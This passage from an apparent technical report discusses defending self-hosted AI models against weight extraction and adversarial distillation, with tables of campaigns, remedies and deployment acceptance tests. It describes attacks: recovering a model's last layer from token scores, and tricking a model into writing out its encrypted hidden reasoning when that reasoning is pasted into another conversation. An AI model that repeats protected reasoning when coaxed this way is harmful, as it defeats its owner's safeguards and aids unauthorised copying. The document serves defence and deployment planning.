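In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this as a cheap and widely used way to pass skills to a smaller model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill someone else's. The student has different weights and may be a different size, but it gains some of the skill the owner was selling. Encrypted memory can't prevent this, because paying customers receive the answers in readable form.

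Answers can also reveal some of the actual weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A tiny model might have two internal numbers and a three-word vocabulary, with a last layer that uses the first number as the first score, the second as the second score, and their sum as the third. An outsider who sees the scores (1, 2, 3), then (4, 1, 5), then (2, 2, 4) will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. The scores vary in only two independent ways, so the model has two internal numbers. The rule connecting the scores comes from the last layer's weights.

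Real models have thousands of internal numbers and vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, but the same algebra works. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from the choice of coordinates for the internal numbers. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, the last layer holds about 525 million weights, or 6.5% of the total, and the attack doesn't recover the layers below it. An owner who ships a model can mostly prevent the attack by turning off the option to return scores. The release policy covers the server's start-up settings, so the customer can't turn the option back on and still get the key.

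Distillation has since become the bigger worry. The numbers below come from the companies whose models were the targets.

| Published | Accused company | Period | Exchanges with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Not stated | Over 16 million, through about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million, through 25,000 accounts |
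| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot AI, in part | 24 and 25 July | 16,000, from 4,000 users |

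The February figures are from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the September ones are from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported the June count, which Anthropic had given to US senators. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their counts would include some exchanges twice. OpenAI's number, from *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), covers only the two days when the activity grew sharply. By 28 July, OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

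Many of these campaigns targeted the model's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, which is especially good training material. Developers hide it, and some give the customer an encrypted copy or a reference code that the model can use later in the same conversation. According to Johnson, the attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke its encryption or got into a database. Instead, the attackers got the model, which could read the reasoning, to repeat it. Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek using much the same method on Claude.

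There is little documentation of the accused companies' side. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who called distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Tian formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic's September report also accuses. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper when the article was published. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. Anthropic has explained its February findings in more detail, citing network addresses, account data and confirmation from other companies. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also blame Chinese developers in a joint advisory from September 2026. The evidence that the campaigns happened seems strong, but it is less clear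 how much they improved the copies, because the number of exchanges measures only how much the attackers collected. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns used.

### What the owner can no longer see

Anthropic caught these campaigns by watching its own service. A single distillation prompt, such as a request to act as a careful data analyst, can look harmless, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Other clues included shared payment methods, synchronised timing and networks of resellers.

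On the hospital's servers, the company gets almost none of this information. There is one account, the payment is legitimate, and the protection that hides patients' records from the company also hides distillation prompts. At 4,840 tokens a second, one eight-GPU server could generate about 418,000 1,000-token answers a day. It could match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three laboratories in February in about 38 days, without any fake accounts. The company might see only one key request in that time.

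An owner that can't read prompts also can't tell whether a customer is using the model to write malware. This helps explain why Anthropic's strongest models come with rules on keeping and reviewing prompts, wherever customers buy them. Customers who want secrecy dislike those rules for good reason. No technical design removes the conflict entirely, but the available remedies differ in how much they reveal and to whom.

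| Remedy | What the owner learns | What it costs the customer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit inside the CVM | Nothing | Less capacity at busy times | Slows distillation without stopping it |
| Filter inside the CVM | Nothing, or that a filter was triggered | Some refused requests | The customer can test it in private |
| Metering | How much the customer uses the model, and when | Some information about its business | A patient attacker can look like a busy customer |
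| Review of flagged prompts | The text of those prompts | Secrecy, for the flagged prompts | The filter has to flag them first |
| Hidden reasoning and scores | Nothing | Less insight into how the model reached an answer | Final answers still teach a student |
| Contract terms | What an inspection turns up | The inconvenience of inspections | Works only if someone suspects a breach |

A rate limit is simple, and the owner can set it tightly if it knows how much the customer needs. Suppose the hospital's staff ask 40,000 questions a day and the company sets the limit at 60,000. Collecting 16 million answers would then take 267 days instead of 38. But a counter stored only on the hospital's machine is easy to reset by restarting the CVM or restoring an old disk. The key service should keep the count instead, for example by attaching an allowance of two million answers to each key it releases.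 When the approved software has used up the allowance, it erases the weights and has to request another key.

The model owner can learn more from metering. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for several signals that don't require reading prompts, such as heavy use relative to the subscription's size and new accounts that run at full speed from the first day. An owner would also have reason to ask why a hospital uses the model at the same rate all night. But usage figures also reveal something about the customer, such as when a law firm is preparing a large case. By default, NVIDIA's blueprint denies the model owner access to the customer's operational logs, so the two sides have to negotiate any metering in advance.

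Filters inside the CVM can read every prompt without showing it to a person. Some evidence suggests that filters discourage attackers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on distilling Claude Fable's hacking skills because of its safeguards, then switched to models it thought were less well protected. But in another case, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic could see those requests because they ran on its own service. A customer with its own copy of a model could try as many tricks as it liked without being detected, unless the filter reported how often it was triggered.

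Some defences try to make a model's answers less useful for training a copy, a process called distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) sorts these defences into altering answers, poisoning them and limiting how many an attacker gets. It notes that providers have had no sound way to judge whether the benefit justifies the harm to honest customers. Developers may also be testing the defences too gently. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a well-known defence looked effective right after distillation but failed once the copy was also trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A serious competitor would include this extra training. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is defensible when the account is fake, but a hospital could never accept a model that might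 deliberately give its doctors slightly wrong answers.

Hiding the model's reasoning has better support. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, treats exact reasoning as the thing most worth protecting. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's API also drops the hidden reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, and the approved software shipped with a model could apply the same rule. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated task is going wrong. A hospital has an even stronger claim to see why a model suggested a diagnosis, so the model's owner may have to show it a summary and accept some leakage.

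For most self-hosted models, it makes sense to tie a usage limit to the key, collect a few usage totals, leave scores out of the output, and forbid training on the answers by contract. Reviewing prompts is worth the loss of secrecy only for models that could do serious harm, and an owner that insists on reviewing them should probably keep such a model on machines it can monitor.

### What to ask for before accepting a deployment

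NVIDIA advises the parties to agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and the release policy, without necessarily showing each other all their source code. For software that handles customers' data in high-security deployments, it also recommends source review, an outside audit or an SBOM, which is a list of every component in the software. The parties should also run tests on the real machines, because the installed system may not match the one described in the documents.

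| Test or document | Acceptable result | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Start a server with one altered program file | No key, and an entry in the release log | Both |
| Start one with debugging on, then one with a GPU outside confidential mode | No key either time | Both |
| Start a withdrawn image | No key | Owner |
| Cut off the key service and restart one server | The others run for as long as promised; the restarted one recovers when the connection returns | Buyer |
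| Send prompts containing an invented phrase, then search the logs, error reports and outgoing messages for it | The phrase appears only where the logging rules allow | Buyer |
| Request token scores and hidden reasoning | The server returns neither, unless the contract allows it | Owner |
| Rebuild the image from source | The same hash as the one in the policy | Both |
| List of people who can change the policy or its approvers | Named people, two for each change, none employed by the customer | Owner |
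| Outside audit report | It names the hash now in use and lists what the auditors couldn't examine | Both |
| List of all data sent to the model's owner | Matches the contract | Buyer |
| Terms for updates and the end of support | Notice before the owner withdraws a version, and a plan in case the owner goes out of business | Buyer |

The invented phrase shouldn't contain real patient data, because the test may find it. An audit report covers only the version the auditors saw, and after the first driver update the hospital will be running a different image. The company and the hospital should therefore repeat the refusal tests after every update and agree on which changes are large enough to need a new audit.
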